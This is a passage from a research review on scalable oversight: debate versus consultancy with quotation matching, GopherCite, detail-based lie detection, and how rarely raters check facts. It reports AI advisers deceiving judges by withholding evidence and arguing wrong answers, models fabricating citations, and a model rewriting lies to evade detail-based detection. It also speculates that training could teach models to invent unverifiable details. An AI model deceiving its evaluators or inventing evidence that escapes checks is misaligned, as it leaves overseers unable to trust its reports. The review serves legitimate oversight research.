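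Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, although every highlighted quotation was genuine.

Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story in verified quotations (5.8% against 3.5%). Consultants supplied an average of 402 characters of new quotation per round over 4.0 rounds, while the two debaters together supplied 362 per round over 2.7 rounds.

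When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges' accuracy was similar in debates and consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan and colleagues used stronger model advisers on the same kind of question. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants could write 300 words, which kept the total length equal. In the main test, 21 paid judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Language models also judged the arguments.

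| Advisers and judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not reported | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 advisers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not reported | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisers, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisers, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

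Model judges did barely better with a single adviser whose quotations were verified than with no adviser. A model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5% accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasive arguments. With stronger selection, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Although a program had checked every tagged quotation, selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. The consultancy result bears on whether seeking approval makes wrong answers more convincing, but GPT-4-Turbo was the judge in this part of the work, and the researchers selected among a model's outputs without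 retraining it.

### How the matching works

Khan and colleagues describe their matching procedure in enough detail to follow it by hand.

1. The debater puts tags around each quotation.
2. A program strips the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and puts both in lower case.
3. The program searches the story for the exact string that results.
4. If it finds the string, it marks the quotation as verified. If not, it marks it as unverified.

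Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The program ignored untagged text in ordinary quotation marks, and judges were supposed to treat it as unverified.

Suppose a story contains these two sentences: "Tom told the harbour master that Mara sold the boat in March. It was a lie, and by June he had admitted it." The question is whether Mara sold the boat, and the debaters offer four quotations.

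| Type | Quotation | String the program searches for | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "It was a lie, and by June he had admitted it." | it was a lie and by june he had admitted it | Verified |
| Repunctuated | "It was a lie; and by June, he had admitted it!" | it was a lie and by june he had admitted it | Verified |
| One word changed | "It was a lie, and by July he had admitted it." | it was a lie and by july he had admitted it | Unverified |
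| Exact but misleading | "Mara sold the boat in March." | mara sold the boat in march | Verified |

The third quotation fails because it gets the month wrong, which is irrelevant to the question. The fourth passes, although the story presents it as Tom's lie.

An unverified mark does not prove that a quotation was invented. The program would reject an honest quotation shortened with an ellipsis, because the words on either side of the gap are not next to each other in the story. It would also accept a question quoted as a statement, because it discards punctuation.

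Khan and colleagues separated invented quotations from altered ones by labelling a quotation "fake" if it was longer than seven words and had no word sequences in common with the story. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, and it produced fewer fake ones than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker debaters generally used more quotations that were fake or matched the story poorly.

### What the check contributes

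If a program checks and marks every tagged quotation, an invented one can no longer gain approval by going unchecked, provided the judge penalises unverified quotations.

Judges do not always pay attention to whether a quotation is marked as verified. Khan and colleagues took debates on 150 questions and changed only the marks, either removing them or relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified. With the first set of instructions, the model judge was about equally accurate in every version, so it was ignoring the marks. They then rewrote the instructions to stress that only verified quotations deserve trust. Accuracy was then high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the right side's were. Even with these instructions, they report, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations.

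The check also seems to have affected which arguments won approval. The program marked quotations before the second copy of GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive argument. With every model Khan and colleagues tested, debaters used more verified quotations on average when the researchers selected for persuasiveness. Selecting for approval can therefore favour real quotations if the evaluator can see which ones are real.

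In another comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge, accuracy was highest when advisers could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, take this as a sign that quote verification contributes more to accuracy than argument does. That is slightly overstated, because the arguments-only version removed both the quotations and their verification. Genuine quotations might have helped the judge even without verification marks.

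None of these experiments isolates the effect of checking. Changing the verification marks in finished debates shows how a judge responds to the marks, but the debaters wrote those arguments expecting their quotations to be checked. A full test would tell debaters that nobody will check their quotations, then compare how much they invent and how accurate the judges are with the results of debates with checking. Checking could have a large effect on human judges, since 13 of the 16 who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations.

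### Other tasks and contested claims

Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with language models as judges. The main debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. In three tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see, and a program marked their quotations the same way as in Khan and colleagues' work. The other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no source text to quote.

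Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. In tasks with an article that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge also did clearly better with debate than when answering alone. In the other tasks, debate gave little or no benefit over answering alone. Verification may not explain this difference between tasks, because judges who could not see the article also had the most to learn from any adviser.

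Kenton and colleagues also examined consultants who defend whichever answer they believe is right, which is closer to how an ordinary assistant behaves. Judges found these consultants about equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Fiction suits this research because judges have no prior opinion about what happens in an obscure story. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges with strong existing views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested such judges, using disputed claims about subjects such as COVID-19 and arguments that cited sources. Debate again led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. A story is the final authority on questions about it, but a web page can contain the quoted words and still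 be wrong, so matching a quotation to its source is only a first step in checking disputed claims.

### GopherCite

A system can also prevent a model from inventing quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduces GopherCite, which answers a question with a short claim and a supporting quotation. It is based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters.

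GopherCite sends the question to Google Search and gives the model text from the pages it finds. The model then writes a claim, a document title and a quotation in a fixed format. While the model writes the quotation, a program can restrict it to text that exactly matches a retrieved document, which Menick and colleagues call *constrained sampling*. Without this restriction, the model copied quotations exactly about 75% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The other 25% could include anything from small copying errors to invented sentences.

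Menick and colleagues trained the model on human preferences. Raters saw two answers with their quotations, judged whether each was plausible and supported, and chose the one they preferred. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that all of it was true. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 of these comparisons. The reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the document, to match the information the raters had. Withholding the document is less risky when a program guarantees that the quotation is real, a safeguard missing from the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

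The table shows how often raters judged an answer both plausible and supported. The margins of error are between 6 and 8 percentage points.

| Method | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

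In the last two rows, the reward model chose the best answer. Training on approval raised the share of supported first answers by about 10 percentage points on both sets of questions, though each set had only around 120 questions. This suggests that training on human approval can make answers better supported when raters see genuine evidence. But the raters' verdicts are also the measure of success, so some of the gain could come from quotations that only seem to prove the claim.

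A quotation can be copied exactly and still not support the answer. In an earlier version without fine-tuning, Menick and colleagues gave Gopher a few examples and forced it to quote verbatim. Raters accepted 20.7% of its answers to requests for explanations. Raters accepted 42.1% when a program instead chose the sentences that most resembled the answer, although the two versions also differed in how they selected answers. GopherCite writes its claim before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the quotation reflects why the model gave that answer.

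A supported claim can also be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and found no improvement in truthfulness. They explain that a document can support a claim that isn't true of the real world, for instance if the document describes a fictional one. GopherCite also did not filter out unreliable pages, so it could repeat their falsehoods.

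### Selective quotation, paraphrase and unquoted claims

Matching can expose an invented or altered quotation, but an adviser can mislead a judge without using one. Michael and colleagues published a debate about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether he did this to use the agents as scapegoats, which was the right answer, or to have them cause trouble for the Americans.

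The debater with the wrong answer quoted a real line in which Pashkov favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After the first round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance. The opponent then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, which directs suspicion at them. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the same line to defend the wrong answer, and the judge did not reach the right one. Michael and colleagues picked this example because it shows the contrast between debate and consultancy well.

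Their wider analysis of errors supports this, since a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from the judge in 52% of the roughly 25 consultancies that the judge got wrong. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of their failed consultancies. They explain that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist.

An opponent can supply the missing passage but may fail to find it. Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of the judges' wrong decisions to poor use of evidence by the debater with the right answer, mainly a poor choice of quotations. This problem could be worse with a large body of scientific literature than with a short story.

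The program also misses false paraphrase, because it checks only the words inside the tags. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, new quotations made up only about 27% of the text, and advisers could describe the rest of the plot however they liked. The higher accuracy with quotations alone suggests that this freedom matters. Khan and colleagues conclude that letting advisers add their own words helped the side with the wrong answer, at least with a model as judge.

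Searching a story for a quotation cannot confirm or refute a consultant's claim that nothing in the story supports the other answer. After practising the role, participants in the study by Michael and colleagues listed this claim among their tactics for dishonest consultants. Judges can also go along with a consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence, which Khan and colleagues found in 14% of failed consultancies.

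Khan and colleagues add that stronger models may have learned things in training that they cannot easily cite, and quotation matching cannot check claims based on them.

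## Checkable detail as a sign of honesty in people and in models

Someone who cannot check a claim may still judge it by how detailed it is. This is reasonable with human speakers, because people who describe something they did usually give more detail than people who invent a story. Psychologists explain the difference partly by how memory works and partly by liars' fear of getting caught. Neither explanation applies easily to language models.

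### Reality monitoring and trivial details

In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described *reality monitoring*, how people decide whether they remember an event or only imagined it. They argued that people have to infer a memory's source from its contents because the source isn't recorded with the memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, and information about place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the person's own thinking. Someone who wonders whether they locked the door might recall how stiff the key was, or might only recall meaning to turn it.

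*Qualities of the unreal* (1986) extends this reasoning to what people say about their memories. Researchers who study lying then applied it to suspects and witnesses. A liar has not experienced the event, so a false account should contain fewer perceptual details. The theory predicts this difference only on average, since some people imagine things vividly.

Jurors may use the same cue. In 1988, Bell and Loftus published two experiments on detail in eyewitness testimony, and in a 1989 paper they called the influence of minor details "trivial persuasion". In the first experiment, mock jurors considered a civil case in which the eyewitnesses for each side disagreed. The relative amount of detail in the testimony influenced which witnesses they believed and how much negligence they assigned to each party. The second experiment concerned a robbery and murder, and the amount of detail in the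 prosecution witness's testimony influenced judgements of guilt. Some participants inferred that a witness who gave more detail remembered both the trivial details and the culprit better.

That inference may be wrong. *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* (Psychology and Society) cites research by Wells and Leippe (1981) in which people who identified a culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less accurately. It also cites four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no significant effect on judgements of honesty. In the checking threshold, the approval that an unchecked detail gains (g) may therefore be clearly positive in some settings and close to zero in others.

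### The verifiability approach

Liars also have a strategic reason to avoid details that an investigator can check, because any of them might expose the lie. But an account with few details looks suspicious. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, predicted that liars would leave out checkable details where they could. In their study, 38 people wrote about their activities during a recent 30-minute period, either truthfully or falsely. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers, and an equal number of uncheckable ones.

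This method of judging statements is called the *verifiability approach*. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) show how a liar can give vivid details that nobody could confirm or refute. In their example, a man says that a rabbit startled him in a park and made him drop his last cigarette on the wet grass.

In their scheme, coders first mark each detail about place, time, or what the person did or perceived. A detail then counts as verifiable if an identifiable person took part in the activity or witnessed it, or if the activity left a record, such as a card payment or camera footage. Emotions do not count as details. Take this short invented alibi:

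"At ten past two I bought a coffee at the library café and paid by card. Then I sat on a bench behind the building and watched a squirrel dig in the wet grass. I was nervous about my exam."

| Words | Kind of detail | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| At ten past two | Time | Yes, from the payment record |
| I bought a coffee | Action | Yes |
| at the library café | Place | Yes |
| and paid by card | Action | Yes |
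| Then | Time | No |
| I sat on a bench | Action | No |
| behind the building | Place | No |
| watched a squirrel dig | Perception | No |
| in the wet grass | Perception | No |
| I was nervous about my exam | Emotion, so not counted | |

The alibi has nine details, four of them verifiable. A thief could safely invent the squirrel, but the café's records could show that he never bought the coffee. The coders count the details that someone could check, but they never contact the café. The method relies on the liar's fear of being checked, so if it works, it doesn't need an actual check.

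### How well the cue works in people

*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer, 2021) combined 28 experimental results and found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars. The difference between the two averages was 0.49 standard deviations (d = 0.49). *The verifiability approach* (Palena and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 results from 1,532 people and found a similar difference of 0.42. Neither analysis found a reliable difference in unverifiable details.

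These effects are moderate. At d = 0.49, a randomly chosen truth teller gives more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A difference of this size is useful for comparing groups, but using it to judge individuals would lead to many mistakes.

Investigators can try to widen the gap in checkable detail between truth tellers and liars by telling suspects that they will check the details. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and gave half of them this warning before they wrote. Among those warned, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars gave 7.0, a very large difference (d = 1.14). The idea is that the warning encourages honest people to mention evidence that liars don't have, such as a card payment.

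Verschuere and colleagues repeated the warning condition with 72 people in Amsterdam. The 34 liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the 38 truth tellers went about their normal business on campus. An experimenter then accused everyone of the theft and asked for a written alibi. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 verifiable details, and liars gave 3.8. The difference (d = 0.50) was in the predicted direction but less than half as large as in the original experiment, and its confidence interval almost reached zero. Truth tellers had only 15 minutes of activity to describe, compared with 30 in the original, which may have limited what they could report.

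The total number of details, whether or not they could be checked, separated the two groups better than the number of verifiable ones did (d = 0.80). The same was true of the original data, where d was 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for verifiable ones. These results somewhat favour the memory explanation over the fear of checks, though truth tellers may also have more to say.

Only 46% of the Amsterdam participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details. Among those 33, the difference in verifiable details was slightly larger (d = 0.64), but the group is too small to show that expecting a check matters. Participants in a laboratory can guess that no psychologist will obtain the security footage, while a real suspect might be less sure.

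The published literature may also overstate the effect. All 13 of the earlier published reports that Verschuere and colleagues cite had at least one of the method's three inventors as an author. Results ranged from no effect to d = 1.22, and large effects for a single sign of lying have tended to come from the first few studies of it. Publication bias (a preference for publishing positive results) would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that such bias occurred. Some null results were published, including one from Jupe, Vrij and colleagues, who could not tell lies about people's occupations from the truth by counting verifiable details.

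The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer found that it was larger for alibis but smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, and real suspects have a very strong one. Palena and colleagues call for field studies as well as replications.

### Judging by detail alone

Ordinary readers don't spend time on every phrase as coders do. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tested whether untrained people could detect lies better by considering only how detailed a statement was. They ran nine studies with written alibis, transcripts, videos and live interviews. The table gives the accuracy for the studies that reported it as a percentage.

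| Studies | Judging by detail alone | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, written alibis | 65–67% | 50–52%, using any cue they liked |
| 6, live interviews | 79% | none |
| 8 | 58.9% | 54.3%, using four cues |
| 9 | 66.4% | 59.1%, using four cues |

People who judged only how verifiable the alibis were did about as well as those who judged detail (69–70%). The participants in Studies 8 and 9 who used four cues also considered detail, so the other three seem to have distracted them.

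In the live interviews, interviewers scored each person's account from 0 to 10 for detail and accepted it as true if it scored at least 6. They accepted 91% of the true accounts and 33% of the false ones. Detail is informative here because scores of at least 6 were nearly three times as common among true accounts as among false ones. If half of all accounts are true, the chance that an accepted one is true is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.33), or about 73%. The figures come from only 44 interviewees.

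Verschuere and colleagues limit their conclusion to memories of events that truth tellers are willing and able to describe in detail. They also warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. Looking for detail can also make people worse at detecting lies. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, only 23% of observers told to look for detail detected the deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those not told to. The instructions also led observers to find the interviewee more believable. Perhaps looking for detail made people more willing to believe whatever they heard.

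*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* argues that total detail, although the most diagnostic verbal cue, is unsuitable for detecting lies in practice. One reason is that investigators usually have to transcribe an interview before they can count the details, which takes too long in settings such as border crossings. A language model's answers are already in writing, so their details would be easy to count, but the count would be difficult to interpret.

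### Premises that fail for language models

The case against treating checkable detail as a sign of honesty in language models rests mainly on how the models work. A witness who saw an event can recall how it looked, while a liar has to make that up. A language model did not see anything it describes. It produces true and invented dates in the same way, by choosing probable next pieces of text, and an invented date takes no more computation. A true detail may still be more probable if the training text repeated it often, but when the model lacks the fact, it can produce an invented name or number just as fluently.

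A human liar also has to remember invented details and keep them consistent under later questioning, whereas a model can refer back to its earlier answers throughout a conversation, and in most conversations nobody questions it closely. Its invented details can still contradict each other, as the Australian figures did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to notice.

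Language models also have no fear of being checked. A suspect who invents a card payment may go to prison because of it, but a false reference has consequences for a model only if training penalises it, which requires a rater or a program to look the reference up. The fact-checking reward that Chen and colleagues used provides such a check. It resembles the warning to suspects, except that the system actually carries out the search and the result changes how the model behaves.

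The verifiability approach also assumes that speakers know when their statements are false. A witness who is sincerely mistaken about the name of the café has no reason to leave it out. Likewise, if a model fills a gap in its knowledge without representing the result as false, its errors should contain as many checkable details as its correct statements. The approach could apply only to strategic fabrication, and only if the model had learned that some details are riskier than others.

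Checkable detail is a sign of honesty only if truth tellers can supply it. A model may have learned a correct answer in training without learning its source, and may invent a reference if a user asks for one. A sparse answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong, and admitting that it has no source may be the more honest response.

If these points are right, a reader who treats detail in a model's answer as they would in a person's will be overconfident. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that 90% of right and wrong answers alike contain names, dates or figures. An answer with such details then still has a 50% chance of being right, but a reader used to people like the interviewees above would put the chance at about 73%. If wrong answers contained more detail than right ones, detail would count against an answer.

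Training might also make models behave more like human liars. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained switched to another tactic once they filtered out its false confirmations. By analogy, if training always checked a model's references, the model might learn to support wrong answers with invented mechanisms, which are harder to look up. Checkable detail would then become a better sign of truth than it is now. This is speculation, because Williams and colleagues did not study supporting details.

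### Tests on text from language models

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) comes closest to testing whether detail is still a sign of honesty when a language model does the writing. Of the 505 autobiographical stories in the study, 243 described something that had happened to the writer, and people made up the other 262 from somebody else's summary. Readers who judged the original stories by detail could tell the two kinds apart slightly (d = 0.30), while readers who judged truthfulness directly could not.

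The researchers then had a language model rewrite the false stories to seem truthful to people who judge by detail, and the difference disappeared (d = −0.04). When the model instead rewrote the stories to fool a simple text classifier, judging by detail still worked (d = 0.36). Detail therefore stopped working as a cue only when the rewriting targeted people who relied on it. Training on human approval could in principle have the same effect without anyone instructing the model, if raters favour detail.

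The rewritten stories averaged 242 words and the true ones 360, but readers rated them almost equally detailed (6.9 out of 10 for both). So readers seem to have responded to how detailed the stories felt rather than to how much they contained. Human lies also differ from a model's own factual errors, and the experiment did not count verifiable details separately. Detail was already a much weaker cue on these stories than in the 2023 studies, where the differences for judging by detail were mostly close to 1 or larger.

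Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, compared ChatGPT's writing with people's, using 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines. They compared emotion, analytic style, adjectives and readability, but not whether a reader could check the details. ChatGPT's hotel reviews are all false in the sense that it never stayed at the hotels, so the reviews can't be used to tell whether its true statements differ from its false ones.

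A program can in principle count the verifiable details in a text. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) uses named-entity recognition, which labels names, places, times and quantities. The paper counts the distinct ones as a measure of verifiability, based on the theory that liars avoid details that can be checked.

The program counts details differently from human coders. In the alibi above, it would probably find only one entity, the time, because "the library café" is not a proper name and a card payment is not an entity. It would miss most of the details that an investigator could check. With language models, the more serious problem is that an invented entity scores as highly as a real one. The quotation about Australia that Wen and colleagues' model apparently invented contains a person, a country, a sum of money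 and a percentage. Those four entities would make it score as more honest than "I have no figure for this", which contains none.

Two earlier results also suggest that models, unlike liars, do not avoid checkable detail. When Naboulsi asked about works that do not exist, more than half of the answers contained a fabricated citation, though the prompt did not ask for citations. A careful liar would leave citations out because anyone can look them up. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, the most persuasive conditions produced far more claims than average, and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate, the reverse of the usual pattern in people. However, the conditions used different prompts and models, so this result does not show that a given model's detailed answers are more likely to be wrong than its brief ones.

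A direct test would ask one model many questions of similar difficulty and measure whether answers with more checkable details are more often right. It would have to control for answer length, since longer answers contain more details. Researchers could then repeat the test on copies of the model trained with and without fact-checking, to see whether the risk of being checked makes detail a better sign of accuracy, as the verifiability approach would predict. None of these experiments ran such a test, so the claim that detail is a weak sign that a model is right is plausible but has not been tested directly.

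## How often raters, readers and AI judges check details

The effect of an invented detail on approval depends partly on how often somebody checks it. Few studies record checking itself, and most record something related, such as a click on a link, a vote for an answer or a missed error.

If raters or the AI judges that often stand in for them miss an invented detail, it can earn reward in training, whereas a detail that only ordinary readers miss mostly affects just those readers.

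No AI developer appears to have published how often its raters look up details in the answers they score. The available evidence comes from researchers or annotators they hired.

### Time and instructions for raters

*CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark for models that criticise other models' answers, strongly urged its annotators to verify facts through internet searches, but that instruction doesn't show how often they did. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) provides better evidence, because its annotators recorded the web address and passage behind each judgement. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims using the recorded passages. For 94% of those claims, all three labels agreed on whether the claim was true. But these annotators were building a test for fact-checking programs, so checking was their main job.

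Thorough checking takes a long time. The 94 answers in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) contained 661 claims worth checking, or about seven per answer. Annotators could settle 439 of them with evidence that a program had already found, but had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222. At Illingworth's rate of two minutes per claim, checking seven claims would take 14 minutes.

Raters may have far less time than that. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check two answers for a list of errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair, close to the limit that Wen and colleagues set. Hosking and colleagues asked the workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They also prompted the models to write more cautiously or more assertively, and they themselves labelled a sample of about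 60 answers in each style.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in normal answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones. The samples are too small to show that assertive answers contained more errors, but the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is large. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

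A rater can search and still overlook an error, so a missed error does not prove that nobody searched. Another result suggests that the workers relied on general impressions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated this answer lower than the answer it was paired with over 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked such answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factuality regardless of the request, and they seem to have assumed that a bad answer was also false.

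A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to the ratings used in RLHF. These workers were not told to check facts and, judging by their pay, spent less than 90 seconds on each pair. Factual errors lowered their scores much less than refusals did. This was in 2023, and developers may now give raters more time or better tools.

### One false detail among true ones

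Someone who gives a single verdict on a whole text might accept a false detail because the rest is accurate. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) looked for this in four benchmarks of summaries. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so a five-sentence summary with an invented figure in one sentence should fail even though the other four are faithful.

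The benchmarks contain only one verdict per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence separately. They combined these judgements by taking either the minimum (one bad sentence fails the summary) or the average. The average correlated better with the benchmark verdicts for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the average. To test this, Zhang and colleagues labelled 492 sentences by hand. They calculated that, even with the models' error rates, the minimum would have fitted better than the average if annotators had applied the strict rule.

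They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries with a "faithful" verdict, and 61 were indeed unsupported. Depending on the benchmark, 2% to 40% of summaries with that verdict had at least one sentence flagged by all five models.

The two benchmarks with the clearest pattern have problems. In one, more than half of the hand-checked "sentences" were fragments or otherwise unclear. In the other, HaluEval, the faithful summaries are reference summaries from a news dataset, so their labels may be weak evidence of how annotators judge.

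A follow-up analysis is more convincing. It used about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled one at a time, and split each into about five smaller claims. The average claim score again fitted the human labels better than the minimum score, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. All five models flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 13.9% of the sentences people had approved in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. These cases resemble a single invented name or number in an otherwise accurate sentence.

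These annotators had the source document and were labelling benchmarks, not training a model. A "faithful" verdict also doesn't show whether an annotator missed the error or noticed and forgave it. If raters do the same, invented details would be more likely to raise approval in either case, because missing errors lowers the effective checking rate (q) and forgiving them lowers the penalty for getting caught (l).

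### Readers and links

Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their searches. Users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those results pages, and an ordinary search result in 8%.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. People may click just to read more, or they may check a claim by running another search. Many searches involve nothing worth verifying. Pew matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. But even if Pew missed two clicks for every one it counted, users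 would have opened a cited source in only 3% of visits.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, observed more checking in an experiment, though by a looser measure. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw web pages that a search had found for the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions. The researchers counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address.

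Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Some checks may have been accidental, and the count would miss anyone who looked up the answer in another window. Readers can sometimes spot a random citation from its web address, which may have nothing to do with the question, but they can't tell from the address whether a relevant-looking page supports the claim.

Citations raised participants' trust in answers, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Ding and colleagues' interpretation is that people were more likely to check answers they already doubted. Because that may be so, the result doesn't show that checking reduced trust.

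Answers with random citations that participants had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A citation found to be irrelevant may therefore leave an answer about as trusted as one with no citation. If raters react the same way, discovering a fake reference could barely lower their rating, and occasional checking would do little to discourage invention. However, the comparison is small, and participants may not have realised that the citations were random.

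### Votes for answers with citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two answers by models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

Irrelevant citations helped answers win almost as much as supporting ones did. In the statistical model, an answer's odds of winning rose by about 31% for each unit of advantage in irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) and by about 34% for each unit in supporting ones (0.29). The units are normalised, so one unit is not one citation. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

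If most voters had opened the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped an answer much less. But the votes don't show whether voters checked the sources, and the analysis is only correlational. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations.

Search Arena is part of Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train their general reward model. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to reward citations whether or not they support anything, much as Naboulsi's surface-feature scorer did.

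*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that citations to the underlying data tended to make correct claims seem more accurate, so trusting a claim more because it is cited is not always a mistake.

### Several invented details in one answer

An answer with more invented details gives a reader more chances to catch one. Suppose an answer contains five, and a reader checks each with a probability of 5%. If the checks are independent, the chance that the reader checks at least one is

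1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23%. The 5% is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on independence. If the reader checks either everything or nothing, the chance is only 5%. It can't exceed 25%, which would require that the reader never checks more than one detail.

Checking probably isn't independent, because some people check much more than others. If every participant in the experiment by Ding and colleagues had checked each answer with the same 9.8% probability, about 64% of them would have checked at least one of their ten answers, but only 42% did. The chance for five details could therefore be well below 23% for a typical reader and well above it for a suspicious one.

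It is unclear whether a model gains from inventing more details. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and were more likely to check the answers with five. This suggests that four extra fake references would increase the risk of detection without increasing trust, but the votes in Search Arena are evidence against this.

### Fabricated evidence and AI judges

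An AI judge without a search tool cannot look up a detail. It can only compare the detail with what it learned in training, so experiments on such judges measure how often the judges miss errors, not how often they check details.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models resist false claims backed by invented evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty, and drafted three short social media comments to support each claim. Another copy of the model criticised each comment's authenticity, and a third rewrote it to be more credible. The tested models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or below counted as spotting the falsehood.

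| Hard false claims spotted | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
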